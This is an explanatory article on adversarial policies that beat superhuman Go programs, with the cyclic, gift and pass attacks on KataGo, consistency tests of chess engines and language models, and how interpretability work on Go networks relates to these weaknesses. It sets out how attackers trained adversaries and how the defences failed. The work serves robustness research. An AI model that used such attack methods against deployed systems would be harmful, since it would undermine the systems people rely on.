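# Predicting the exploitable weaknesses of strong AI models from their internals

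## What a blind spot is and what counts as predicting one

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which KataGo built a large ring of stones, let its opponent surround the ring, and lost the whole ring and then the game. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple defence until move 189, and the team's Go expert thought that someone who had played for only a few months might have found that defence.

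KataGo combines a neural network with a search procedure. A neural network is a long calculation whose results depend on millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, so no programmer writes the rules the network follows, and a network that does well on almost everything can still fail on some narrow kind of input. Researchers mostly discover such failures by trying inputs until the network fails. Interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, might let them find a weakness before any opponent has used it.

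### Blind spots and exploitable weaknesses

A blind spot is a class of inputs that share some feature and on which a generally strong model consistently makes serious errors. A single blunder doesn't count, since no program plays a game as complex as Go perfectly. An exploitable weakness is a blind spot that an opponent or user can deliberately trigger and benefit from.

Some errors fail that last condition. Wang and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Lan and colleagues made KataGo play poorly by adding two chosen moves to a Go position, at least when KataGo searched fewer than 50 positions per move. The two moves barely changed who was likely to win. But no opponent could have forced the altered position in a real game, because its move history included a bad move that KataGo would have had to choose itself. An attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves could simply make it resign.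 Language models are more exposed in this respect because a user can type any text, whereas a Go player has to reach the bad position through legal moves while the opponent also chooses moves.

Game theory has a measure for this. Hold the program's way of playing, v, fixed. Its exploitability is

max over a of u(a, v) − u*

where u(a, v) is the average result that an opponent a achieves against v, and u* is the result the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. Nobody can compute this for Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions. What researchers can do is train an adversarial policy, a player whose only purpose is to beat one particular opponent, even if it plays badly against others. KataGo's opponent in the ring game was one of these, and its method is now known as the cyclic attack. Whatever such a player wins is a lower bound on exploitability. A failed search for one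 proves much less, since a better attacker may exist. Wang and colleagues also look for a telltale pattern: the adversary beats the program, the program beats some third player, and the third player beats the adversary. An adversary that was just better at Go would not lose to the third player.

### How the game programs work

Most of these programs are modeled on AlphaZero, a single system that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) from scratch (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *AlphaZero*). The same design works for different games, but each game needs its own trained network, since a network trained on chess cannot play Go well (see the textbook *Learning to Play*, 2026). KataGo uses this design with additions for Go, which its developer, Wu (2020), describes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*.

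The network passes a board position through a stack of layers. Its policy network gives each legal move a probability of being good, and its value network estimates who will win. In KataGo the two share most of their layers and split only near the end, so researchers also call them the policy head and the value head. Another head predicts which player will own each point on the board at the end of the game. That prediction speeds up training, but KataGo does not use it to choose moves.

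Before each move the program searches a tree of possible continuations. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly follows the move c with the highest score

V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average value of the positions after c examined so far, P(c) is the policy network's probability for c, N(c) is the number of times the search has already tried c, and N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. When the path reaches a position not yet in the tree, the program adds it, evaluates it with the network and updates the averages along the path. The number of positions the program examines this way before a move is its number of visits.

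The second term in the score directs the search towards moves that the policy network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. After 100 tries at a position, a move with a probability of one half that has been tried 60 times gets a bonus of 0.09. An untried move with a probability of one in a thousand gets 0.011, so the search may not reach it for a long time, even if it is the only move that saves the game. Unlimited search would remove every mistake, but a real search relies on the network both to pick which moves to examine and to rate the positions they lead to, so an error in the network can survive a lot of searching.

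The program trains by playing against itself and needs no human games. Random noise is added to the policy probabilities so that it sometimes tries unusual moves. The policy network learns to match the share of the search's tries that went to each move, and the value network learns to predict who won. As the networks improve, the search gets stronger and produces better training targets for them.

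Self-play can leave a program with exploitable weaknesses because the program learns from positions that come up when it plays itself, and these include few examples of positions that neither side heads for. Such positions are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the model learned from, and an opponent with other habits can steer towards them. In idealised form, self-play converges on a Nash equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can exploit. In practice, it should at least expose any trick that is easy to find.

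### How a language model works

Most language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describe the design as a series of additions. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then adds two things to the vector at every position:

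new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The running sum makes it easy for a researcher to remove or replace a single component's contribution and leave the others in place.

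### Tools for looking inside

An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that a network computes internally for a given input. One layer of the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 256 channels, each with a number for each of the 361 points on the board, so one position produces 92,416 activations in that layer. Researchers try to connect activations with concepts, which are properties of the input that people can define, such as king safety in chess. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so most methods look for directions, which are weighted combinations of many activations.

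A probe is a small model, usually linear, trained to detect a chosen property from another model's activations. For example, a researcher might label positions by whether the king is safe, then train the probe to recover those labels from one layer's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in that layer, but later layers may not use it. Barez and colleagues also warn that a probe may pick up something that merely correlates with the label. Finding blind spots this way is also difficult because a researcher has to think of a property before probing for it.

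Ablation and activation patching test how parts of a network causally affect its output. In ablation, a researcher removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average, and measures the change in output. Patching copies activations from one run into another. If a value network is right about one Go position and badly wrong about another that differs by a single stone, copying activations between the two runs one layer at a time would show where the error enters. With many such tests, researchers can map a circuit, the set of components that together carry out one task. The map is often incomplete because networks tend to compute the same answer in several ways.

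Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations to shift behaviour. A common method is to average the activations over examples of a behaviour, subtract the average over examples without it, and add a multiple of the difference while the model runs. If the behaviour changes reliably, the direction has some causal influence on it, though possibly through a path the model does not normally use.

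The logit lens shows what a network would answer if it stopped at an earlier layer. In a language model, a researcher takes a vector from a middle layer and applies the final step that converts vectors into token scores. This shows at which layer the eventual answer appears, or whether a better answer ranked first at earlier layers. Middle layers may store information in a form that the final step can't decode properly, so a garbled reading is weak evidence that the information is missing.

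A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to reproduce a model's activations using a few active features out of many, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. Its training penalises each feature it switches on, and it typically has several times as many features as the layer has dimensions. Researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. They don't have to list the concepts beforehand, which makes the method attractive for finding failures that nobody suspects. However, Barez and colleagues report that features can duplicate or absorb one another and can differ between training runs, and that some play no causal part in the model's behaviour.

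### Degrees of access

All of these tools need white-box access, which means access to a model's weights, activations or gradients. A gradient measures how much an output would change if an input or a number inside the network changed slightly. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes five levels of access.

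| Access | What the tester has | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test sets, attacks by hand or by automated trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, often the probabilities of outputs | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Freedom to run any process on the model, but not to copy its weights | Gradient-based attacks, interpretability, further training |
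| White-box | The full system | The same, plus copying the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, internal test results | Checks on how the developer built the model |

The term "grey-box" has no fixed meaning. Wang and colleagues call their attack grey-box because it could feed any position to KataGo's network and read the result, but could not see the weights. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), grey-box access can include inner activations and further training on the tester's own data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds a model's written reasoning to the category, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) limits it to logs, prompts and similar records, and excludes internals. For the question of whether internals reveal weaknesses, the useful boundary is between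 a network's final outputs and its inner layers. The attack on KataGo used only the outputs, so it counts as an attack from outside.

White-box access also doesn't guarantee understanding, because a gradient-based attack can use the weights to find an input that makes the model fail without anyone learning why it fails.

### Five questions for every study

Finding something odd inside a network is easier than predicting a failure from it. In an advance prediction, someone uses the model's internals to identify a failure before anyone has observed it, then confirms it by running the model. An after-the-fact explanation uses internals to account for a failure already known from behaviour. Readers can use five questions to tell the two apart and judge how much a given result is worth.

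1. Was the failure unknown beforehand? A researcher who already has failing examples can compare them with ordinary ones until some activation differs, and among tens of thousands of activations some will. Audits with a planted flaw, a hidden behaviour trained into a model so that auditors can be scored on finding it, are a halfway case: the auditors do not know the failure, but somebody does.

2. Did the internals name the inputs that would fail? "This layer handles captures poorly" is a lead. A prediction has to be specific enough for another person to construct the failing inputs, or at least to pick them out.

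3. Was that confirmed by running the model? Until then the account is a hypothesis, however plausible it looks. The misses count as well, and Barez and colleagues list selective reporting of favourable examples among the field's standing problems.

4. Could an opponent bring it about? Lan's altered Go positions fail this test. A prediction can be correct and still concern a blind spot that nobody is able to exploit.

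5. Would black-box testing with the same effort have found it? Effort includes researchers' time as well as computing. A yes would not make the prediction wrong, but it would remove the practical reason for opening up the network. This is also the question that studies most easily leave unanswered, because many interpretability methods, according to Barez and colleagues, come without an adequate comparison against behavioural testing or other simple baselines.

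## What attacks from outside have found in Go and chess programs

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that found the cyclic attack on KataGo without anyone having to guess the weakness first. Nobody is known to have used this strategy between KataGo's release in 2019 and the adversary's discovery of it. Any method based on internals has to do as well as such attacks or find weaknesses that they miss.

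During a game, the adversary could make only the moves open to any player, placing a stone or passing, but unlike an ordinary opponent, it could also query KataGo's network for its outputs. KataGo did not change while the adversary trained.

### How the adversary trained

In self-play, a program predicts its opponent's replies with its own policy network, which makes sense because the opponent is a copy of itself. An adversary that did the same would prepare for the wrong opponent. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the tree search at the points where it is KataGo's turn to move:

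1. At the adversary's turns, the search picks the move with the best score, much as KataGo's own search does.
2. At KataGo's turns, the search sends the position to KataGo's policy network and draws a move from the probabilities that come back.

The search can then find lines that work against KataGo in particular, even if a sensible opponent would refute them. This version treats KataGo as if it moved without searching. A more exact version runs KataGo's full search at each of its turns, but that multiplies the compute needed by the number of visits KataGo uses, so the team mostly used the first version.

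The adversary learned only from its own turns, since the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. It started from random weights because the attackers could not copy KataGo's, and because they expected a random start to encourage exploration, whereas a copy might have become a stronger ordinary player. A random network loses almost every game against KataGo, so it gets hardly any examples of winning. KataGo's additional training targets, such as who will own each point on the board, helped because a program can learn from them even in lost games. The team also used a curriculum in which the adversary first played an early saved version of KataGo, moved on to later versions whenever its win rate passed a threshold, and finally played the latest network with more and more search.

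### The pass attack, the patch and the cyclic attack

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. KataGo was using the Tromp-Taylor rules, a rule set for computer Go in which the game ends after both players pass and every stone still on the board counts as alive. The adversary secured one corner and left scattered stones in the area KataGo controlled. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and KataGo got no points for the territory around the scattered stones. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. When KataGo used just 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, or 88% if the adversary used the search that took more compute.

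Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, objected that players normally remove such dead stones before counting, and that the adversary would then have lost. The objection is fair, and the pass attack is weak evidence of how well KataGo plays Go. Wang and colleagues patched KataGo so that it could not pass while passing might still change the result. The patched program was about as strong as before and won all 1,000 games against the pass adversary. The team then repeated the training against the patched program and found the cyclic attack.

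In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The cyclic adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones. KataGo can usually save the ring by capturing that group, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

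| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Unpatched | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits, and ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary's 72% win rate at ten million visits comes from only 50 games, so it could be off by more than ten points either way, but search clearly doesn't remove the weakness at any practical budget. The adversary used 600 visits per move, did no better with more, and lost to human amateurs.

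The weakness also changed as KataGo trained. Adversaries that beat an early version did not do well against later ones, and the adversary that beat the latest network did poorly against the early version. A weakness found in one saved version, by any method, may therefore be absent from the next. The team looked inside the network for the cause only after the attack had shown them which positions to compare.

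### Other programs and human attackers

Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. These rates are low, but notable for a player that amateurs can beat and whose search modeled its opponent as KataGo.

People did much better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games, without computer assistance. According to Wang and colleagues, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Other players later used cyclic attacks against several more programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

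These human wins are black-box in the strictest sense because the players saw only moves. But the players learned the idea from an adversary that had queried KataGo's network throughout the adversary's own training. The wins therefore show that a person can exploit the weakness with very little access, but they don't show that a person could have found it with so little.

Wang and colleagues describe a separate project in which Timbers and colleagues used a similar method on a private copy of AlphaZero. The attack reached a 90% win rate against it without search and 65% at 800 visits, so KataGo is not the only Go program that a specially trained opponent can beat.

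### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. This stopped the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network at 32 visits. But after more training against the defended networks, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks and added two defences of their own. They trained new adversaries against each defended program, usually with a fraction of the computing used to train the program.

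| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a bigger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the last round | 4,096 | 59% |
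| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack depends on eyes, not rings. Eyes are enclosed empty points, and a group with two of them can never be captured. The adversary leaves a group that is dead because it cannot make a second eye. KataGo then plays a pointless stone that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but that would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. The adversary therefore gets its second eye, and the group lives. The team's web page *Positional adversarial training* follows one such game. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24, made a harmless gift at move 206, revived a large group at move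 344 and lost the game through another gift at move 366. KataGo's network has an input that marks moves forbidden by the repetition rule, so missing information does not explain the mistake.

After the team reported the gift attack and a new cyclic attack, KataGo's developer added positions from both to the training data. The bigger-ring attack then beat the May 2024 network. Pelrine reproduced these attacks by hand, though the gift attack worked only against KataGo at 1 visit. The cyclic attack beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits after more than 20 failed attempts, and the bigger-ring attack beat the same network at 4,096 visits after two.

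For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In KataGo's training, 18% of games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries but not the final one. It was also somewhat weaker in ordinary play, since the original KataGo network won 66% of games against it at 4,096 visits. The defence did help against an adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds, which won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

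The third defence tested whether the weakness comes from KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues replaced the network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained it from scratch by self-play. At 32,768 visits it played at about the level of top humans, yet it lost 78% of games to a retrained cyclic adversary even at 65,536 visits. At 512 visits it also lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never played against it. The weakness therefore does not require convolution. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only its equals may settle on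 a way of judging groups whose flaws those games never reveal, but they did not test this explanation.

An amateur could have found the right defence against each of these attacks. KataGo learned to handle each known attack fairly easily, but attackers could beat it again by making small changes to the ring. Testers working from outside could only show that a weakness remained by training another adversary, and they had no sign of the gift attack until an adversary found it.

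The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. The release notes for KataGo 1.16.5 show that training was still under way in May 2026, so current networks have had at least two more years of training. No one seems to have published a test of whether a newly trained adversary can still beat them.

### Misleading Go programs with extra stones

In their attack on single positions, Lan and colleagues added one or two stones to positions from game records, changing the estimated chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points. They used KataGo with 800 visits as the reference for the chance of winning. An attack succeeded if the tested program's estimate was then off by at least 50 points, or if it chose a move that lowered the chance of winning by that much.

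Checking every combination would have taken too long, so the search worked backwards from the end of each game. A stone that matters late in the game probably matters earlier too, so the search could skip it in earlier positions. The search also checked the tested program's answer first and used the slow judge only if that answer had changed a lot. This first check ruled out over 99% of candidates.

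Without search, all four Go programs failed on at least 92% of the games. KataGo using search with 50 visits still misjudged the winner in 58% of games and chose a losing move in 68%, though this test used only 19 game records. Three amateur players checked a sample of the results and could confirm every bad move by programs without search, but only 70% of those by programs with search, whose mistakes were subtler.

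No opponent can force these positions in a real game, but they offered a clue about the cause of the failure. KataGo's choice of move seemed to depend too heavily on which move came last. Averaging its policy over two orderings of the same moves reduced the success rate of one-stone attacks on KataGo without search from 84% to 58%. This partial explanation and partial fix came from studying only KataGo's inputs and outputs.

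### Chess engines

None of these studies reports an adversarial policy that beats a top chess engine, though one may still exist. Wang and colleagues list other games as future work. The chess studies test single positions by checking the engine's evaluations against rules that any correct evaluation must obey, so the tester does not need to know the right answer.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied four such rules to Leela Chess Zero, an engine modeled on AlphaZero. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling should not change the evaluation, and neither should swapping the two sides' pieces along with the player to move, or playing the only legal move. Playing the engine's own recommended move should change it very little. Leela's evaluations range from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and the researchers counted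 how often two evaluations that should agree did not.

| Check | Positions | Differ by more than 0.05 | Differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large errors were rare, but some would matter in play. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move that gave the opponent a chance to force checkmate, and its estimated chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after the move was played. Eight times as much search reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions and keeps those with the largest disagreements. With this method, differences above 0.5 appeared in 0.2% to 0.5% of positions, compared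 with 0.05% for random sampling at the same search setting. These errors are serious, but they don't amount to a blind spot, because the study did not identify a feature that the failing positions share or a way to reach them in a game.

Symmetry tests can also exaggerate an engine's weaknesses. Méndez and colleagues had reported many violations in Stockfish, a leading engine that uses a different kind of search. In 2025, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, reproduced them under the original conditions, in which Stockfish looked ahead only 10 half-moves and many positions were random or artificial. With the two sides swapped, over 10% of positions failed even the loosest test, which allowed evaluations to differ by 100 centipawns (one pawn). They then tested 21,000 positions from real games, with Stockfish looking 20 half-moves ahead.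 Violations of left-right symmetry averaged 3.4% across all thresholds and almost disappeared when the test allowed differences of more than 30 centipawns.

Martin and colleagues found the cause of Stockfish's disagreements by reading and editing its source code. Stockfish lists legal moves in a different order for a position and its mirror image, so a limited search explores different lines. When they forced the same order, most disagreements vanished. They concluded that this was a normal effect of the search, not a bug. Their explanation does not account for Leela's errors.

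### Language models as chess evaluators

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave similar tests to six language models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models evaluated positions, given in a standard text notation, in centipawns. Each model evaluated 500 pairs of positions per test, and the researchers called a pair consistent if the two evaluations were within 300 centipawns of each other, roughly the value of a knight or bishop.

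All six models did badly when a board without pawns was rotated by 180 degrees. The best model was consistent on 10.6% of pairs and the worst on 1.6%. The models often called the rotated position illegal. In 818 answers they said one side had more than one king, although each side had exactly one in every position, so they had apparently misread the notation. Left-right reflection was much easier, with up to 76% of pairs consistent. GPT-5.1 was consistent on 97.4% of pairs when the second version was a description in ordinary English.

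The rotation failure is consistent and easy to trigger, but it is not a blind spot in a strong chess player. Even before any transformation, the models' evaluations differed from Stockfish's by more than three pawns on average. Hu and colleagues also ran the tests in late 2025, and five of the six models answered without a separate reasoning stage, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

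## What inspection of Go networks showed before and after the cyclic attack

The cyclic attack became public at the end of November 2022, and *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* (2022), a thread on a Go server's forum, has an update about it dated 30 November. By then, players and programmers had spent years collecting positions that Go networks misjudged, including some with large groups that were about to be captured. They had come closer to finding the networks' weakness with ring-shaped groups than the surprise at the attack suggests, but almost entirely by running networks on test positions rather than looking inside them.

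### Liberties, eyes and the early warnings

A group's liberties are the empty points adjacent to its stones. Points are adjacent only along a row or column (Hayward, 2022, *Go Basics*). To capture the group, an opponent must fill all its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of an empty board has four liberties, and two stones side by side have six.

An empty point enclosed by a group is called an eye. The opponent can capture a group with only one eye by filling its outside liberties, then playing in the eye to take its last liberty. This fails if the group has two separate eyes, because a stone played in one has no liberties while the group still has the other. To judge whether a group is safe, a program therefore has to consider eyes and liberties across the whole group.

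Users of Leela Zero found positions in which its network could not tell that a large group had only one liberty left, or would have only one after a certain move. Issue 877 in the project's public tracker collects these positions. In *Some Questions about Lizzie/LZ*, posted on another forum, KataGo's developer, Wu, writing as lightvector, said that the best network designs of the time generally could count the liberties of small groups but not those of large, sprawling ones. Both warnings date from before Leela Zero's development stopped in 2021.

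Leela Zero's developers wanted to keep human Go knowledge out of its inputs, so the network had to work out liberties from the positions of the stones alone. Wu reported that, as far as he could tell, supplying liberty counts as inputs removed the blind spots about running out of liberties.

KataGo has these inputs, but the adversary's training games show that they did not solve the problem. The Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team reviewed games from successive stages of training. About 220 million steps in, the adversary was consistently beating KataGo without search, mostly without a ring. It lured KataGo into building a large group with few liberties and placed many capturable stones around it. KataGo then failed to detect that the group was running out of liberties. It often lost by filling one of its own last two liberties to keep two groups connected. This early attack won almost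 no games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The old weakness was therefore still in the network, but search corrected for it. The adversary did not rely mainly on rings until about 270 million steps.

Wu has explained that a correct liberty count may not be enough, because the outcome of a fight depends on how many moves the opponent would need to capture a group. For example, capturing a group with two liberties takes three moves if one liberty is an eye and the other is a point where the opponent has to make a preparatory move before playing safely. KataGo receives the number of liberties as an input but has to learn the number of moves needed for capture from experience.

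The gift attack, which depends on the rule against repeating positions, is a simpler case of a network not using information it has. Wu found that the network's raw outputs on such positions did not change when he switched to a different version of the repetition rule.

### Who knew about the ring

In a forum post from around the end of 2022, quoted by luigi in *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu recalled testing ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero "a couple years ago" and finding that both had great difficulty with groups that connect back to themselves in a ring. Go players call one such shape the two-headed dragon. According to Wu, the new development was a program that deliberately played for these positions.

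Wang and colleagues did not know about the weakness until they had trained their adversary, and they write that nobody knew it could be exploited consistently. Wu's account is compatible with theirs, since a person can know that a network misjudges a shape without knowing that an opponent can produce the shape in game after game. Wu wrote his recollection after the attack, so it is weaker evidence than a dated post from the time of his tests would be.

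The rarity of large rings helps explain why nobody had followed this up. Wu estimates that less than 0.1% of games naturally produce a ring that is large enough to cause trouble and surrounds a group not already safe for other reasons. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. Such rings were no longer rare when KataGo played the adversary. Even in the ten of the adversary's losses that the team's expert examined, it had got KataGo to build a ring or a ring with one stone missing.

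People could also construct other kinds of failure without access to internals. Wang and colleagues describe a hand-made position in which Black has several disconnected columns of stones and can always win by following a simple rule. If White plays between two columns, Black connects those two, and otherwise Black connects any two columns. The connected stones eventually surround and capture a large white group. When KataGo plays both sides from this position, Black loses 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that the rule is hard for KataGo because Black has to follow it without error over a long sequence of moves. No position like this one would arise in a real game, but an earlier position of the same kind, built by a member of the team, inspired the project.

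In December 2017, before the attack, Wu published pictures of activations from a small network trained only to predict human moves. One set looked much like a map of the areas each player would control, although the network had never been trained to predict territory or the winner. The pictures did not point to any failure.

### How Leela Zero reads ladders

Ladders were another known weakness. In a ladder, the attacker reduces a stone to one liberty. The defender extends to escape, the attacker again leaves only one liberty, and this repeats diagonally across the board. The defender loses all the stones in the ladder if it reaches the edge, but escapes if it runs into another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker. The attacker is then usually in serious trouble. The outcome can depend on a single stone dozens of moves away.

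A hand-written routine helps KataGo with ladders by supplying extra inputs. In an experiment with such an input, Wu found that the program stopped misreading common ladders but became worse at rare positions in which chasing a broken ladder is correct because the forcing moves help to kill a group elsewhere. The inputs also didn't remove every ladder error. *KataGo Ladder Blindness*, a forum post from December 2021, describes a ladder that the latest networks at the time misread even with a lot of search, although an older KataGo network read it correctly.

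Haoxing Du, then an intern at Redwood Research, studied how Leela Zero evaluates ladders, choosing it because its inputs include no ladder features. Du published the results in 2023, after the cyclic attack was public. The study used a network with 40 blocks of 256 channels, without search, and tested it on 50 pairs of boards. In each pair, the ladder worked on one board and failed on the other because of a breaker. The policy network gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

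Du then used activation patching. While the network processed a board without a breaker, Du replaced some of its activations with those from the matching board with a breaker, and measured

effect = (log p(patched) − log p(no breaker)) / (log p(breaker) − log p(no breaker))

where p is the probability of the ladder move. An effect of 0% means that the patch changed nothing, and 100% means that it accounts for the whole difference between the two boards.

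Patching channel 118 in the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9%, compared with 15.7% for the next most important channel. Channel 118 holds 361 numbers in each block, so changing 1,805 numbers was enough to reverse most of the network's judgement. The judgement also forms very early. Information can travel only two points in each direction per block, so in one of Du's examples the breaker could not affect the ladder move in fewer than four blocks.

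Du could not fully explain how the network computes channel 118. A set of 154 combinations of block and channel accounted for only 31.5% of the ladder judgement. The channel also does not detect whether a ladder is present. When Du moved a stone to remove the ladder, the policy changed completely but channel 118 hardly changed, so some other part of the network must detect that a ladder has begun.

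The study covered one of the four diagonal directions and only two starting lengths. Du left out shorter and longer ladders because the network judged them much worse. The network probably did so because players rarely play ladders out, which makes long ones scarce in the training data. The excluded ladders are the interesting ones for finding blind spots, but ordinary testing revealed the network's errors on them, and Du's account explains only how it gets ladders right.

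Forum members had already found specific ladder failures without inspecting the networks' internals. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, xela tested seven Leela Zero networks on two positions, from both the attacker's and the defender's side, with 2,000 search steps each time. One of the smallest networks misplayed a ladder that worked. Three networks with 10 to 20 blocks misjudged a broken ladder because they stopped searching it too soon, after a few moves. A 40-block network judged both positions correctly without reading the ladders out.

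Another forum member then tried a newer network on a continuation of one of these positions. In 1.3 million search steps, the program examined the defender's escaping move only three times. Its estimate of White's chances fell once the member played that move.

One of Du's smaller results was a prediction from internals. The policy network scores passing as well as every point on the board. Du saw from the weights that it computes the pass score mainly from numbers stored along the top edge, with a smaller contribution from the third row from the bottom. This implied that attractive moves on that row would make passing more likely. Du built four positions that are equivalent under the symmetries of Go, and the network gave passing two to three times the probability in the one with attractive moves on that row as in the others.

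The prediction was specific and correct, but the boards were artificial, and Du did not show that the error would lead to a bad move. Comparing outputs on rotated boards, as Fluri and colleagues did with a chess engine, could also have revealed the inconsistency, but not its cause.

### The double-counting hypothesis

Around February 2023, Wu explained in detail why he thought rings cause trouble. Each layer of KataGo's convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points, so a simple way to count a group's liberties is to pass running totals along its stones. Each stone adds its own liberties to the total arriving from one side and passes the result to the other side.

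Consider an idealised row of 12 stones, each touching one empty point that no other stone touches. Each stone estimates the group's liberties by adding its own liberty to the totals arriving from both sides. The totals stop growing once they include the stones at the ends, so every stone reaches the correct answer, 12. If the row is bent into a ring, there are no ends. After t steps, each stone's estimate is

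1 + 2t

This gives a count of 13 after 6 steps and 41 after 20, although the ring still has 12 liberties. To avoid the error, the network would have to track where each liberty came from, which is harder to learn. Wu argues that self-play does little to teach this because large rings are so rare. The network can handle small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, because they are very common and a few layers can recognise the whole shape.

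Wu believes the same thing happens with eyes, and he recommended that researchers look there first. A group with two or more eyes is safe regardless of its surroundings, so the network learns in training to be almost certain that such groups are safe. If it counts part of an eye repeatedly, it will be confident that a doomed group is safe. Having many liberties is weaker evidence of safety, because a group with many can still die. Miscounted eyes would therefore fit KataGo's near-certainty that it is winning until shortly before it loses the ring.

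Wu also tested what triggers the error by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring but kept the group inside it surrounded, the misjudgement consistently disappeared. Whether the ring's liberties were outside it or shared with the inner group made no difference. This answered another forum member, who doubted the hypothesis because KataGo can solve simpler problems with liberties inside a group. Wu found that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another program modeled on AlphaZero, also badly misjudged rings.

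These tests are good evidence that the ring itself triggers the error, but they do not show that the network counts anything twice. Any method of judging groups that fails on rings would give the same results. Wu said he was more than 70% confident in the explanation, allowing for mistakes in the details as long as convolution and a shortage of examples were the main causes.

KataGo's later training supports the part about scarce examples. Within two months of adding ring positions to a small share of self-play games, Wu saw the network's predictions change greatly for many of those positions. *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* includes an example in which the probability of the correct move rose from 2% to 7.8% over a few successive networks. The networks learned basic ring positions first and only later began to handle rings with larger eyes. This gradual progress does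 not show how the error arises, because a network might correct a faulty counting rule little by little or learn many kinds of ring separately.

### What changed at layer 26

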